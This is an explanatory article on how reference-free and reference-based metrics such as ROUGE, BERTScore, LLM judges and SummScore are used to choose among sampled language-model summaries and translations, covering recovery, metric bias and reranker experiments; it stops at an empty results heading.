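# Reference-free and reference-based metrics for choosing among sampled language-model outputs

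## Two ways to score the candidates

Reference-free and reference-based metrics automatically score machine-written text. A program can use either kind to choose among several outputs that a language model has written for the same input. For example, it can collect five summaries of a news article, score each one and return the highest scorer. A reference-based metric compares each candidate with a gold reference, which is another summary of the same document, usually written by a person, that the evaluator treats as correct. A reference-free metric uses only the document and the candidate summary. *DocAsRef* (Bao, Tu and colleagues, 2022) writes the two kinds of metric as *f*(summary, reference) and *f*(summary, document).

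The two kinds of metric can choose different summaries from the same pool, and neither choice need be the best one. Take a two-sentence news item:

- **Source:** "The city closed the old bridge on Monday after inspectors found cracks. Repairs will take six weeks."
- **Gold reference:** "Cracks force city to close bridge for six weeks."
- **Candidate A:** "The city closed the old bridge on Monday after inspectors found cracks."
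- **Candidate B:** "Cracks force city to close bridge for two weeks."
- **Candidate C:** "Inspectors found damage, so the bridge is shut until repairs finish in six weeks."

A copies the first sentence of the source and leaves out how long the repairs will take. B gets the duration wrong. C is accurate and the most complete, although it shares few words with the gold reference.

### Where the candidates come from

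A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding method uses those probabilities to choose one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so in principle repeated runs give the same text and there is no pool of candidates to choose from. Drawing tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, produces varied text but sometimes selects an implausible token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the combined probability of the implausible tokens at perhaps 3% per step. At that rate, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

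Temperature, written *T*, reshapes the distribution before the draw:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that after "Repairs will take" a model gives probability 0.6 to "six", 0.3 to "several" and 0.1 to "two". At *T* = 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02; at *T* = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. A low temperature makes the wrong word, "two", rare, but no temperature removes it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, or top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, drops the rest and rescales what remains. With *p* = 0.9 the set here is "six" and "several", at 0.67 and 0.33, and "two" cannot occur. The set grows where many continuations are plausible and shrinks where few are, an advantage over the older top-k rule, which keeps the same number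 of tokens everywhere. Aboulalaâ describes nucleus sampling, typically after a temperature adjustment, as the default in deployed conversational systems.

These settings limit what a selector can achieve. Holtzman and colleagues note that lowering the temperature improves quality but reduces diversity. If the candidates are nearly identical, the selector has little to choose between. A high temperature makes the candidates more varied but also lets in bad ones, so the quality of the final choice depends more on the metric.

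Beam search builds a pool without randomness. It keeps *k* partial texts, extends each by every possible token, retains the *k* most probable results and repeats until the texts are complete. Summarisation systems long relied on it because the source document constrains the output tightly and the bland repetition it causes in open-ended writing does less harm there. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still lists summarisation and translation as suitable tasks, while Aboulalaâ reports that conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026. The *k* finished texts can serve as the pool, but they often differ by only a few words. Diverse beam search, a variant that Wang and colleagues describe, splits the beam into groups and favours differences between the groups.

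Developers who use a model through an API may have little control over sampling. According to the documentation for Moonshot's Kimi models, users of kimi-k2.6 cannot change the temperature, the top-p value of 0.95 or the limit of one output per request. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many models, lists Claude Sonnet 5 as ignoring temperature and top-p. Nette's software library manual, *Options and Reasoning Effort*, describes similar restrictions on recent OpenAI and Gemini models. Under such restrictions, developers have to build a pool of candidates by sending the same request *N* times or varying the prompt.

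Once the pool exists, selection takes one line:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}} s(y)$$

The program scores every candidate with *s* and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Practitioners call this reranking, or best-of-N when the candidates are samples. The model's own probability could serve as *s*, and beam search in effect uses it that way. But Aboulalaâ stresses that highly probable text is typical, not necessarily correct, and Holtzman and colleagues found that the most probable long texts are often generic, repetitive and awkward. So developers look for a score from outside the model.

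### ROUGE and BERTScore

Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE, the standard reference-based metric for summaries, in 2004. It counts the units of text that a candidate *c* shares with a reference *r*. For ROUGE-1 the units are single words, and for ROUGE-2 they are pairs of adjacent words. Write *m*ₙ for the number of *n*-word units in common, counting a repeated unit only as often as it occurs in both texts. Then

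$$P_n = \frac{m_n}{\text{units in } c}, \qquad R_n = \frac{m_n}{\text{units in } r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 P_n R_n}{P_n + R_n}$$

Precision, *P*, falls when the candidate contains words that are not in the reference, and recall, *R*, falls when the candidate misses words that are in the reference. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) point out in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* that recall alone may not penalise a summary for being too long, and that precision alone favours short summaries. *F*₁ balances precision and recall.

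ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest run of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed:

$$P_L = \frac{\text{LCS}(c, r)}{\text{length of } c}, \qquad R_L = \frac{\text{LCS}(c, r)}{\text{length of } r}$$

The two combine into *F*₁ as before, with equal weight on each. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) uses this version and computes it with the rouge-score package, whose results match those of the original Perl script.

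Candidate B has nine words and shares eight of them with the nine-word gold reference, so its ROUGE-1 precision, recall and *F*₁ all equal 8/9, or 0.89. The table gives *F*₁ for all three candidates, computed on lower-case text without stemming (reducing words to their roots).

| Candidate | ROUGE-1, gold | ROUGE-2, gold | ROUGE-L, gold | ROUGE-1, source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (omits the duration) | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
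| B (wrong duration) | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| C (accurate) | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

B has the highest score against the gold reference on every version of ROUGE. Writing "two" instead of "six" loses it one matching word in nine, the same as a harmless change to "for" would. C has the right duration, but it replaces "close" with "shut" and "cracks" with "damage", and each substitution lowers its score. Rudd and colleagues give a similar example, in which a summary of the Apollo 11 mission that says the astronauts went to Mars would get a higher ROUGE score than a correct paraphrase that replaces "lunar samples" with "moon rocks".

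The lower places are less stable. ROUGE-1 ranks A above C, but ROUGE-L ranks C above A because "cracks" is the first word of the gold reference and the last word of A. Stemming would match "closed" with "close" and raise A's ROUGE-1 to 0.38.

BERTScore (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) measures how similar tokens are instead of requiring exact matches. It represents each token by a vector that depends on the surrounding words, pairs the token with the most similar one in the other text, and averages those similarities into precision, recall and *F*₁. It is meant to give credit for paraphrases, which older metrics can miss. For the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" above the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

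### Scores that need only the source

The simplest way to get a reference-free metric is to use the source document as the reference in a reference-based one. The last column of the table shows the ROUGE-1 scores computed this way, and the selector now returns A. Every word of A comes from the source, so its precision is perfect, and leaving out the duration only lowers its recall somewhat. A copy of the whole document would score 1.

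How well the source document works in place of references depends on the metric and on the references it replaces. Bao and colleagues tested this substitution on four metrics, measuring each metric's rank correlation with human ratings of news summaries. On the SummEval dataset, BERTScore's correlation with relevance ratings rose from 0.30 to 0.40, while ROUGE-1 recall's fell from 0.25 to 0.13. On the Newsroom dataset, ROUGE-1 recall's correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.64, but part of that increase reflects poor references, some of which are a single sentence long. SummScore, a reranker for summaries, relies on similarity to the source document.

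Other reference-free metrics test whether the content agrees, whatever the wording, and Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) sort them by mechanism in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. Question-answering metrics generate questions, answer each one from the document and again from the summary, and compare the answers. The question "How long will the bridge stay closed?" gets the answer "six weeks" from the document and "two weeks" from B, so B loses credit. Questions generated from the document test coverage, and A would fail the one about duration. A would pass every question generated from its own text, since those test only whether the document supports what the summary says. In both cases, the score's accuracy depends on the quality of the questions and of the system that answers them.

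Entailment metrics use a model that takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The bridge source contradicts B and supports both A and C. A metric of this type has no ground for preferring C to A, since an omission contradicts nothing. Falke and colleagues also found in 2019 that models trained on the existing entailment datasets were not ready for use on summaries. Ito and colleagues note that any metric that tests correspondence with the source is hard to apply to verbosity, repetition, incoherence and clumsy prose.

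To train an estimator, developers can collect human ratings and fit a model that predicts them from the input and output. COMET-QE does this for machine translation, where annual shared tasks supply many ratings. In other fields, ratings are expensive. A cheaper method is to train the estimator to predict the scores of a reference-based metric, using the gold references that already exist for the training data. The estimator then needs no reference for a new document, but it can reproduce the faults of that metric, and one that predicted ROUGE perfectly would choose B.

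An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate a summary or compare two. The prompt sets the criteria, so one model can grade coverage, accuracy or style, and it can write out its reasons. A judge with access to the source could in principle catch both B's error and A's omission. If the prompt includes a gold reference, the judge becomes a reference-based metric.

### Who chooses and who grades

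A newspaper that uses a model to summarise today's articles has no gold summaries of them, since it would not need the model if it did. A deployed system like this cannot use ROUGE against gold to choose among candidate summaries, but it can use a reference-free metric. Ito and colleagues list reranking as one use of such metrics, along with filtering training data and supplying the reward in reinforcement learning.

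Research datasets do contain gold references, and researchers use ROUGE with them in two ways. They grade the summary that another selector chose, and they score the entire pool to find the oracle candidate, the one that scores highest by the grading standard. No selector could achieve a higher score with that pool. If the standard is ROUGE-1 against gold, the oracle candidate in the bridge example is B, although a reader who knew the source would choose C. An experiment that grades with ROUGE thus measures how well a reference-free metric predicts which candidate has the highest ROUGE score, and a metric that correctly rejected B would score lower for doing so.

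Pseudo-references blur the line between the families. SUPERT, which Gao and colleagues published in 2020, takes sentences from the source by position or centrality, treats them as the reference and applies BERTScore. Chen, Li and King (2021), in *A Training-free and Reference-free Summarization Evaluation Metric*, keep the 12 most central sentences of each document, give more weight to the more central ones, and subtract a penalty for redundancy:

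$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{relevance} - 0.6 \times \text{redundancy}}{1.6}$$

Using the selected sentences instead of the full document modestly raised the score's correlation with overall human ratings of news summaries, from 0.390 to 0.416. But a poor choice of sentences can make the score very misleading. If the pseudo-reference for the bridge story were its first sentence, candidate A would match it word for word and get a perfect ROUGE score.

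A stronger model's answer or the other samples in the pool can also replace the gold reference. Minimum Bayes risk decoding uses the other samples, picking the candidate most similar to them on average. All of these methods have the form *f*(summary, reference), but none needs a human-written summary of the new document, so a deployed system can use any of them to choose a candidate.

### Recovery

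A raw score says little about how well a selector has chosen, because some pools contain nothing good and others nothing bad. Recovery corrects for this by placing the selector on a scale between a random choice and the oracle candidate. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, defines it as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\bar{q}_{\text{selector}} - \bar{q}_{\text{random}}}{\bar{q}_{\text{oracle}} - \bar{q}_{\text{random}}}$$

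where each *q̄* is the average quality, by the grading standard, of the candidates that the method picks across all inputs. Random choice gives 0 and perfect choice gives 1, or 100%. A selector that does worse than chance gets a negative value.

A recovery figure can be interpreted only if the grader is known, as the bridge pool shows. With ROUGE-1 against gold as the grader, a random pick averages 0.479 and the oracle candidate scores 0.889. The selector that uses overlap with the source returns A, which scores 0.286, so its recovery is −47%. If a reader grades instead and gives C a mark of 1, A 0.5 and B 0, the same selector still returns A, but its recovery is 0%. Choosing by ROUGE against gold then has a recovery of −100%.

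Recovery can also be low for a metric that appears to agree well with its grader. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Llama models wrote the responses, and each response had a quality label that served as the standard. Across all responses, GPT-5's scores correlated with the labels at 0.47, a level that many teams would accept. Its recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

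Ties account for part of the shortfall. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and two-thirds of the comparisons between similar candidates were ties. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge ties them all, the selector picks at random and gets about 0.74 on average instead of the available 0.90. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which of two responses was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Choosing between two is easier than choosing among four, and some of those pairs included a deliberately bad response, so the 61.2% recovery does not carry over to larger pools. In stricter tests with four candidates, Landesberg found that pairwise judging did not always help.

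## What theory says about scoring without a reference

A selector's recovery depends on the mistakes its metric makes. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue that reference-free metrics share the mistake of giving too much credit to text that resembles what some particular model would write. Their argument is based on the metric's inputs, so better engineering would not answer it.

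### The metric as a text generator

A system that writes summaries or translations combines a scoring function with a search. The function θ(*x*, *y*) gives a number to each output *y* for an input *x*, and a procedure such as beam search looks for the output with the highest number. A reference-free metric *M*(*x*, *y*) also takes an input and an output and returns a number. From this Deutsch and colleagues infer that the metric is a generation model too, and lacks only a search procedure:

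$$g(x) = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} M(x, y)$$

Here 𝒴 contains every possible text, whereas a reranker considers only the candidate pool. Searching all of 𝒴 is impractical, but a best-scoring text still exists, and no system can score higher on that metric. A reference-based metric needs a third input, the gold reference. A system does not have the reference while writing, so it cannot run the same search for a new document.

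If a metric is a generation model, developers can raise a system's score at test time by searching for high-scoring text, without improving the system. Systems will also score well for resembling the metric's model. A text that is better than that model's best output will score lower for differing from it, even when a person wrote the text. Deutsch and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report reference-free scores as diagnostics, not as measures of progress. Where references are missing, they would rather spend the money on writing some.

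### What the searches found

They tested the argument on three metrics. Prism-src is explicitly a generation model, since it scores a translation by the average log-probability that a multilingual translation model assigns to it given the source. COMET-QE, the trained estimator of translation quality, and QuestEval are generation models only in the abstract sense. QuestEval is a question-answering metric that takes its questions from both the document and the summary. It uses another model to weight the document's questions by how likely a reference summary is to answer them, and its developers trained that model on the reference summaries of CNN/DailyMail, a news dataset.

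Deutsch and colleagues needed a different search method for each metric. For Prism-src, beam search with the underlying translation model was enough. For COMET-QE, they reranked beam-search candidates from Facebook's entry in the 2019 WMT competition, an annual contest for translation systems. For QuestEval, they built each summary from the document's sentences, adding at each step the sentence that raised the score most.

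In every language pair, and on both summarisation datasets (SummEval and REALSumm), the searches produced texts that outscored every competing system on the metric being maximised. Reranking German–English translations gave a COMET-QE score of 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best system in the competition. On reference-based metrics, however, the same outputs were often average or worse. The summaries built to maximise QuestEval had some of the lowest ROUGE-2 scores on REALSumm, which covers 25 summarisation systems.

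Some of the high-scoring errors are obvious to anyone who knows German. For example, *Kater* means both "cat" and "hangover". Prism-src gave −0.4 to a translation in which a man "has only one powerful cat", and a lower score, −1.6, to the reference, which correctly describes a hangover.

Human references generally scored poorly. Nearly all the summarisation systems outscored them on QuestEval, and only one German–English system scored below the reference translations on Prism-src. The pattern was weaker with COMET-QE. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the models inside Prism-src and QuestEval reward familiar features of machine output because they were trained on the same kind of data as the systems they score. COMET-QE was trained on human ratings, including ratings of human translations, which may have reduced this bias.

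### Why the form alone does not prove bias

These results show faults in particular metrics. Knowing which inputs a metric takes isn't enough to tell whether every reference-free metric must have them. A bilingual reader who rates a translation using only the source text also turns an input and an output into a number. Toral (2020), in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, calls this kind of human rating "reference-free". By the same reasoning, the reader is a generation model with a best output of her own, and a system could in principle search for it. If she is a good judge, the search ends in a good translation. A function of this form is therefore biased only if its scores also depart from quality in a way that favors some texts over others.

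A gold reference does not remove the problem either. Once someone has written a reference for a document, ROUGE against that reference is also a fixed function of the candidate. The reference scores highest, and other texts score well by resembling it, which is how candidate B won in the bridge example. Keeping the reference hidden at test time protects the metric. Deutsch and colleagues accept that individual reference-based metrics have flaws but argue that the family at least pushes systems towards human writing. That defence depends on the quality of the references, and some gold references are poor.

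Resemblance to a reference can mislead people too. At WMT 2019, raters judged German–English translations against a reference, and Facebook's system tied with a second human translation. Toral then asked two translators to rank the reference, the second human translation and Facebook's output for 317 sentences, working from the source. They significantly preferred the second human translation to both Facebook's output and the reference. By BLEU, the standard word-overlap metric in translation, Facebook's output was much closer to the reference (35.9) than the second human translation was (21.9). Toral concludes that reference bias seems to have played a part in the original tie.

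The translators found no significant difference between the reference and Facebook's output. This weakens the 2022 experiments' assumption that a sound metric should score human references above the systems. But it does not justify Prism-src's scores, which put nearly every German–English system above the reference, including those that WMT's raters had placed below Facebook's.

A metric can order ordinary texts sensibly even if the text it scores highest is absurd. For example, ROUGE-1 recall against the source gives full marks to a copy of the whole document, yet Bao and colleagues found that it tracked human ratings well on Newsroom. Deutsch and colleagues also hold that the quality of a metric's highest-scoring text limits how well the metric can judge anything better. But a reranker scores only the few texts in its pool, so it only needs to order those correctly.

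Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, found the same in translation. They scored the WMT 2019 systems with the probabilities of their own multilingual model. The model's own translations had middling or worse BLEU scores for most languages, but its probabilities correlated with human ratings of the systems about as well as BLEU did. Better translation models were still generally better metrics. For English–German, the scores of a competition-grade system correlated with human ratings at 0.913, against 0.806 for BLEU and 0.730 for a multilingual model.

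The two groups disagree about favouritism. Deutsch and colleagues used the texts their searches had found as pseudo-references and scored all the systems against them. The BERTScore results correlated at 0.95 with Prism-src's scores and 0.92 with COMET-QE's. For QuestEval, they used a reference-based metric that also works by question answering, and the correlation was 0.88. They conclude that scoring with a reference-free metric is roughly equivalent to comparing systems with the metric's own best output. But if that output is reasonably good, better systems will resemble it more, and the correlation will be high even without bias. The QuestEval correlation also depends on how one measures resemblance, and drops to 0.74 with BERTScore.

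Agrawal and colleagues tested this more directly by checking whether systems close to their scoring model ranked higher than human ratings justified, and found no evidence that they did. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists but did not visibly harm the rankings in that case. Ito and colleagues classify scoring by another model's probabilities as one of several types of reference-free metric, and call for more research into its strengths and weaknesses.

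All of these correlations compare whole systems by their average scores. A candidate pool usually comes from a single model, so a metric's bias toward particular systems cannot affect the choice. But the metric may still score some candidates too highly for reasons unrelated to quality, and reference-based scores are weak evidence about that. Deutsch and colleagues relied on reference-based scores because they could not afford to have people rate every system's output again, which a fair human comparison would have required.

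In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) sampled 128 translations of each source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, chose one by a metric and had raters mark its errors. Across six language pairs, choosing by a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding. Raters found English-to-Malayalam translations chosen by MetricX-QE, a reference-free metric, significantly worse than greedy ones, although other neural metrics scored them as significantly better. Metrics that used the other samples as references had similar failures, so the problem is not limited to scoring from the source alone. Earlier studies had found that raters preferred the selected translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection now helps less because greedy output has improved so much.

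### How much a selector can gain

A simple model shows what a metric's accuracy implies for selection. Suppose that each candidate for an input has a quality *q* and a metric score, that the pairs are independent draws from a joint normal distribution, and that quality and score correlate at *r*. This *r* is the within-input correlation. Write μ for the mean quality of the candidates and σ for its standard deviation, and let *z* be the metric score in standard units, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected quality of a candidate with score *z* is then

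$$E[q \mid z] = \mu + r\sigma z$$

The selector returns the candidate with the highest *z* of the *N* in the pool. Let *m*ₙ be the expected value of that maximum, with the subscript standing for the pool size. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an integral for it:

$$m_N = N \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, \Phi(x)^{N-1} \varphi(x) \, dx$$

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*x*) is the probability of a value below *x*. The integral combines the chance that one candidate scores *x* with the chance that the other *N* − 1 score lower, and the factor *N* is there because any candidate could be the top one. Putting this maximum in place of *z* gives the selector an expected quality of μ + *r*σ*m*ₙ. An oracle chooses by quality itself, which amounts to *r* = 1, and a random choice averages μ. So

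$$\text{recovery} = \frac{(\mu + r\sigma m_N) - \mu}{(\mu + \sigma m_N) - \mu} = r$$

A metric with a within-input correlation of 0.4 recovers 40% of the available gain, regardless of how many candidates there are or how much they vary in quality.

The result predates language models. Brogden (1949), in *A new coefficient*, wrote about choosing job applicants and students by test scores. His "selective efficiency" is the same ratio as recovery, and he had shown that it equals the correlation when the quality of interest rises linearly with the test score and the two have distributions of the same shape. Joint normality satisfies both conditions, as do some other distributions. For five LLM judges that Landesberg tested, recovery was close to the correlation, as predicted. Within-prompt correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 and recoveries from 19% to 69%.

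The gain grows with *N*, although recovery does not depend on it. A University of Washington table gives the expected maximum as 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.87 for 20. Suppose a model's summaries of a document average 60 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The oracle candidate then averages 70.3 points in a pool of four and 78.7 in a pool of 20. The candidate chosen by a metric with *r* = 0.5 averages 65.1 and 69.3, and the metric needs 32 candidates to do as well as an oracle does with four.

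Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 gives about the same gain as increasing the number of candidates from four to six. For a developer starting with 20 candidates, matching that improvement would take about 50, so one who already samples heavily is usually better off improving the metric. The gain is also proportional to σ, so the documents with the most varied candidates contribute most to an average over many documents.

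### Choosing by one metric and grading by another

The same formula applies with a second metric in place of quality. Choosing by metric A raises metric B by ρσ*m*ₙ, where ρ is the within-input correlation between the two metrics and σ is now the spread of B. If a source-based metric and ROUGE against gold correlate at 0.3, taking the best of 20 outputs by the source-based metric raises ROUGE by 0.56 standard deviations, compared with 1.87 for choosing by ROUGE itself.

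According to the formula, choosing by one metric should achieve the same share of the possible rise in a second metric as choosing by the second achieves in the first. The averages that Kovacs and colleagues report allow a rough check. CometKiwi23-XL and CometKiwi23-XXL are two sizes of one reference-free translation metric. Greedy translations averaged 76.8 on XXL. Choosing by XXL raised this to 85.5 and choosing by XL raised it to 81.3, so XL achieved 52% of the possible rise. In the other direction, choosing by XXL achieved 48% of the possible rise in XL. For CometKiwi23-XXL and MetricX-QE, which belong to different families, the shares were 17% and 27%. All four shares probably underestimate recovery, because they are measured from greedy output, which tends to score better than a random sample.

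How well two metrics agree with each other is poor evidence of how well either agrees with quality. Suppose that A and B each correlate with quality at 0.5. If their errors are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Choosing by A then recovers half of the possible gain in quality but only a quarter of the possible gain in B, so an experimenter who graded with B would think A half as useful as it is. If the errors overlap, ρ might be 0.8, and grading with B would make A look much better than it is. ρ could even be as low as −0.5, in which case choosing by A would improve the summaries while lowering their B scores. The poor ROUGE-2 scores of the QuestEval summaries could therefore mean that the summaries were bad, or that they were good in ways the references were not.

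Overlapping errors would also explain why neural metrics overrated translations that other neural metrics had chosen. Combining metrics helps most when their errors differ. If A and B each correlate with quality at 0.5 and their errors are independent, their average correlates with quality at 0.63, compared with only 0.53 when ρ is 0.8. In the human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues, choosing by average rank across a varied group of metrics did significantly better than greedy decoding.

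### Where the formula fails

A correlation reflects all the candidates, but the selector's result depends on the few with the highest scores. The table shows how this affects four hypothetical metrics with fairly similar correlations.

| Metric | *r* | Recovery, *N* = 4 | Recovery, *N* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly normal with quality | 0.70 | 70% | 70% |
| Passes the better half, fails the rest | 0.80 | 68% | 43% |
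| Detects only garbled candidates | 0.71 | 34% | 22% |
| Exact, except for one kind of error | 0.69 | 68% | 8% |

The pass/fail metric has the highest correlation and never passes a candidate from the worse half. But it gives every passing candidate the same score, so the selector picks among them at random. Once a pool contains a passing candidate, adding more candidates cannot improve the choice. Entailment metrics and LLM judges that tie many candidates share this weakness.

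In the third row, a tenth of the candidates are garbled and fall five standard deviations below the average of the others in quality. The metric gives them correspondingly low scores and scores the rest at random, so nearly all of its correlation comes from candidates that are easy to identify as bad. It is useful for avoiding those, but it cannot distinguish an adequate summary from an excellent one.

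The last metric measures quality exactly for 95% of candidates. The other 5% contain an error that raises their score to three standard deviations above the average, although their quality is one standard deviation below it. A pool of four includes such a candidate 19% of the time, and a pool of 20 includes one 64% of the time. When one is present, the selector nearly always returns it. At *N* = 100, the recovery would be negative. The "powerful cat" came from searching for such high scores among far more texts than a pool contains.

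Even without such errors, *r* cannot stay constant as *N* grows if the metric learned from limited data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a metric that learns from *M* pairwise comparisons, again treating the quality of each response as an independent normal draw. However many candidates the selector considers, they prove that the expected gain cannot exceed

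$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1 + 2pM)}$$

where *p* is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. In this model the comparisons carry no information about responses outside them, so a larger pool eventually adds only candidates that the metric has no basis for ranking. The ceiling rises very slowly. With *p* at 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million lifts it from 3.3σ to 4.5σ.

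## The SummScore experiments: choosing by likeness to the source document

Choosing the candidate most like the source document raises ROUGE only when summaries that resemble the document also resemble the gold reference. Two groups of researchers built rerankers between 2021 and 2023, and their results show how often this is true. The first rerankers were trained on gold references to predict which candidates would get the highest ROUGE scores, while the later SummScore learned from the documents alone.

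### Rerankers that learn to predict ROUGE

An estimator that has learned to predict ROUGE on documents with gold references can rank candidates for documents without them.

Liu and Liu (2021), in *SimCLS*, built one from RoBERTa, a language model that turns text into vectors. It encodes the document and the candidate separately, and the candidate's score *h* is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. During training, the candidates for a document stand in order of ROUGE from 1 (best) to *n* (worst), and each pair incurs a penalty if its scores are in the wrong order or too close together:

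$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j>i}\max\bigl(0,\; h_j - h_i + 0.01\,(j-i)\bigr)$$

The best candidate has to outscore the second by 0.01 and the eleventh by 0.1 before the penalties fall to zero. Another term penalises any candidate that outscores the gold reference.

In tests on CNN/DailyMail, the reranker chose among 16 summaries per article from BART, a summarisation model. A random candidate averaged 43.98 on ROUGE-1 (on a scale of 0 to 100), the reranker's choice 46.67 and the oracle candidate 54.36. The reranker's recovery, the share of the gap between random and oracle that it closed, was 26%. CNN/DailyMail has about 287,000 training articles with gold references, so a shortage of examples probably does not explain why the rest of the gap remained. Some of the differences in ROUGE must come from choices of content and wording that the reference writer could have made differently, and no model can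 predict those choices from the article.

Recovery was only 16% on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Liu and Liu attribute the smaller gain to the short, heavily reworded summaries, which leave candidates less room to differ in meaning. But less variation among candidates would shrink the oracle's gain too, so the lower recovery means that the reranker also ranked the candidates less accurately.

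In *SummaReranker*, Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022) gave RoBERTa the document and the candidate together and used it to estimate, for each of several metrics, the probability that the candidate was the best in its pool. A summariser's output on its training documents differs from its output on new ones, so a reranker trained on the first kind of output would be poorly suited to the second. They therefore trained two summarisers, each on half of the articles, and used each to summarise the other half.

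With 30 candidates per article from PEGASUS, another summarisation model, SummaReranker raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 44.56 to 47.16, a gain of 2.60 points. When Ravaut and colleagues instead trained it to find the candidates with the highest BERTScore and BARTScore against the gold reference, ROUGE-1 rose by only 0.44 points. BARTScore rates a text by the probabilities that BART assigns to its tokens. Two selectors that learn from the same references can therefore choose different candidates. Adding 30 randomly sampled candidates to the pool lowered the ROUGE-1 of SummaReranker's choice from 47.16 to 47.04, although the oracle candidate among the 60 scored 57.70.

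*BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) ranks candidates by the summariser's own probabilities instead of using a separate reranker. Ordinary training teaches a summariser to give the gold reference a high probability, but not how to order other texts. When the candidates with the highest and lowest ROUGE for each article were compared, BART gave the better one the higher probability only 54.8% of the time. BRIO raised this to 79.6% by training the summariser with a penalty like the one in SimCLS, applied to its length-adjusted log-probabilities.

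Those pairs were the extremes of each pool. Across 16 PEGASUS candidates per article, the rank correlation between BRIO's probabilities and ROUGE-1 averaged 0.28, compared with 0.12 for BART's. Under joint normality, a selector closes a share of the gap equal to its within-input correlation. If that holds here, a selector with a correlation of 0.28 would close about 28% of the gap, much like SimCLS.

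BRIO reached a ROUGE-1 of 47.28 when it reranked BART's candidates. A second version, which could still generate summaries, scored 47.78 without reranking, so training had given the generator some of the benefit of selection. The improved ordering also let BRIO benefit from a wider beam search. As the number of beams increased from 4 to 100, BRIO's ROUGE-1 rose from 47.78 to 48.23, while BART's fell from 44.29 to 42.79.

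### How SummScore works

All three methods need some gold references for training, although Liu and colleagues found that 100 articles were enough to raise BART's ROUGE-1 from 44.29 to 45.81. Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022), in *Unsupervised Summarization Re-ranking*, designed SummScore to need none. It computes eight features of each candidate, and six of them measure its likeness to the whole source document:

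- **Shared words and phrases:** ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and BLEU.
- **Similar meaning:** BERTScore, BARTScore and BLEURT, a metric that adds further training on synthetic data to the language model BERT.

The other two features depend on the candidate alone. Diversity is the average share of its words, word pairs and word triples that are distinct, so repetition lowers it. The length feature compares the candidate with the average summary length for the dataset, μ:

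$$F_{\text{len}} = \frac{1}{\max(1,\ |\text{length} - \mu|)}$$

If μ were nine words, candidate B in the bridge example, which has nine words, would score 1. Candidate A, with 12 words, would score 0.33, and candidate C, with 14, would score 0.2.

SummScore adds the features together with weights θ that sum to 1, and returns the candidate with the highest total:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{j=1}^{8} \theta_j F_j(y)$$

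To set the weights, Ravaut and colleagues built a pseudo-reference from the sentences of each of about 1,000 validation documents. They tried the first three sentences, three random ones, and the 30% of sentences that overlapped most with the rest of the document, measured by ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L, for five versions in all. For each version, they used random search to find weights that selected candidates with the highest mean ROUGE (the average of the three scores) against the pseudo-references. They first set the weights within the word-matching group and within the meaning group, then balanced the two groups against diversity and length. The weights then stay fixed, so SummScore needs no pseudo-reference to rank candidates for a new document.

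ROUGE therefore appears in both the selector and the grading. Two of the features are ROUGE scores against the source, the search for weights maximises ROUGE against source sentences, and the final test uses ROUGE against the gold summary. This favours SummScore to some extent, since a preference for matching words can carry over from tuning to the test, but the texts to match are different. The bridge story has only two sentences, so its first three sentences would be the whole document. The search would favour weights that return A, whereas ROUGE against the gold summary returns B.

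In *SummScore*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2022) present another metric with the same name. It is a cross-encoder (a model that reads both texts together) trained on human ratings of summaries.

### Results with 20 candidates

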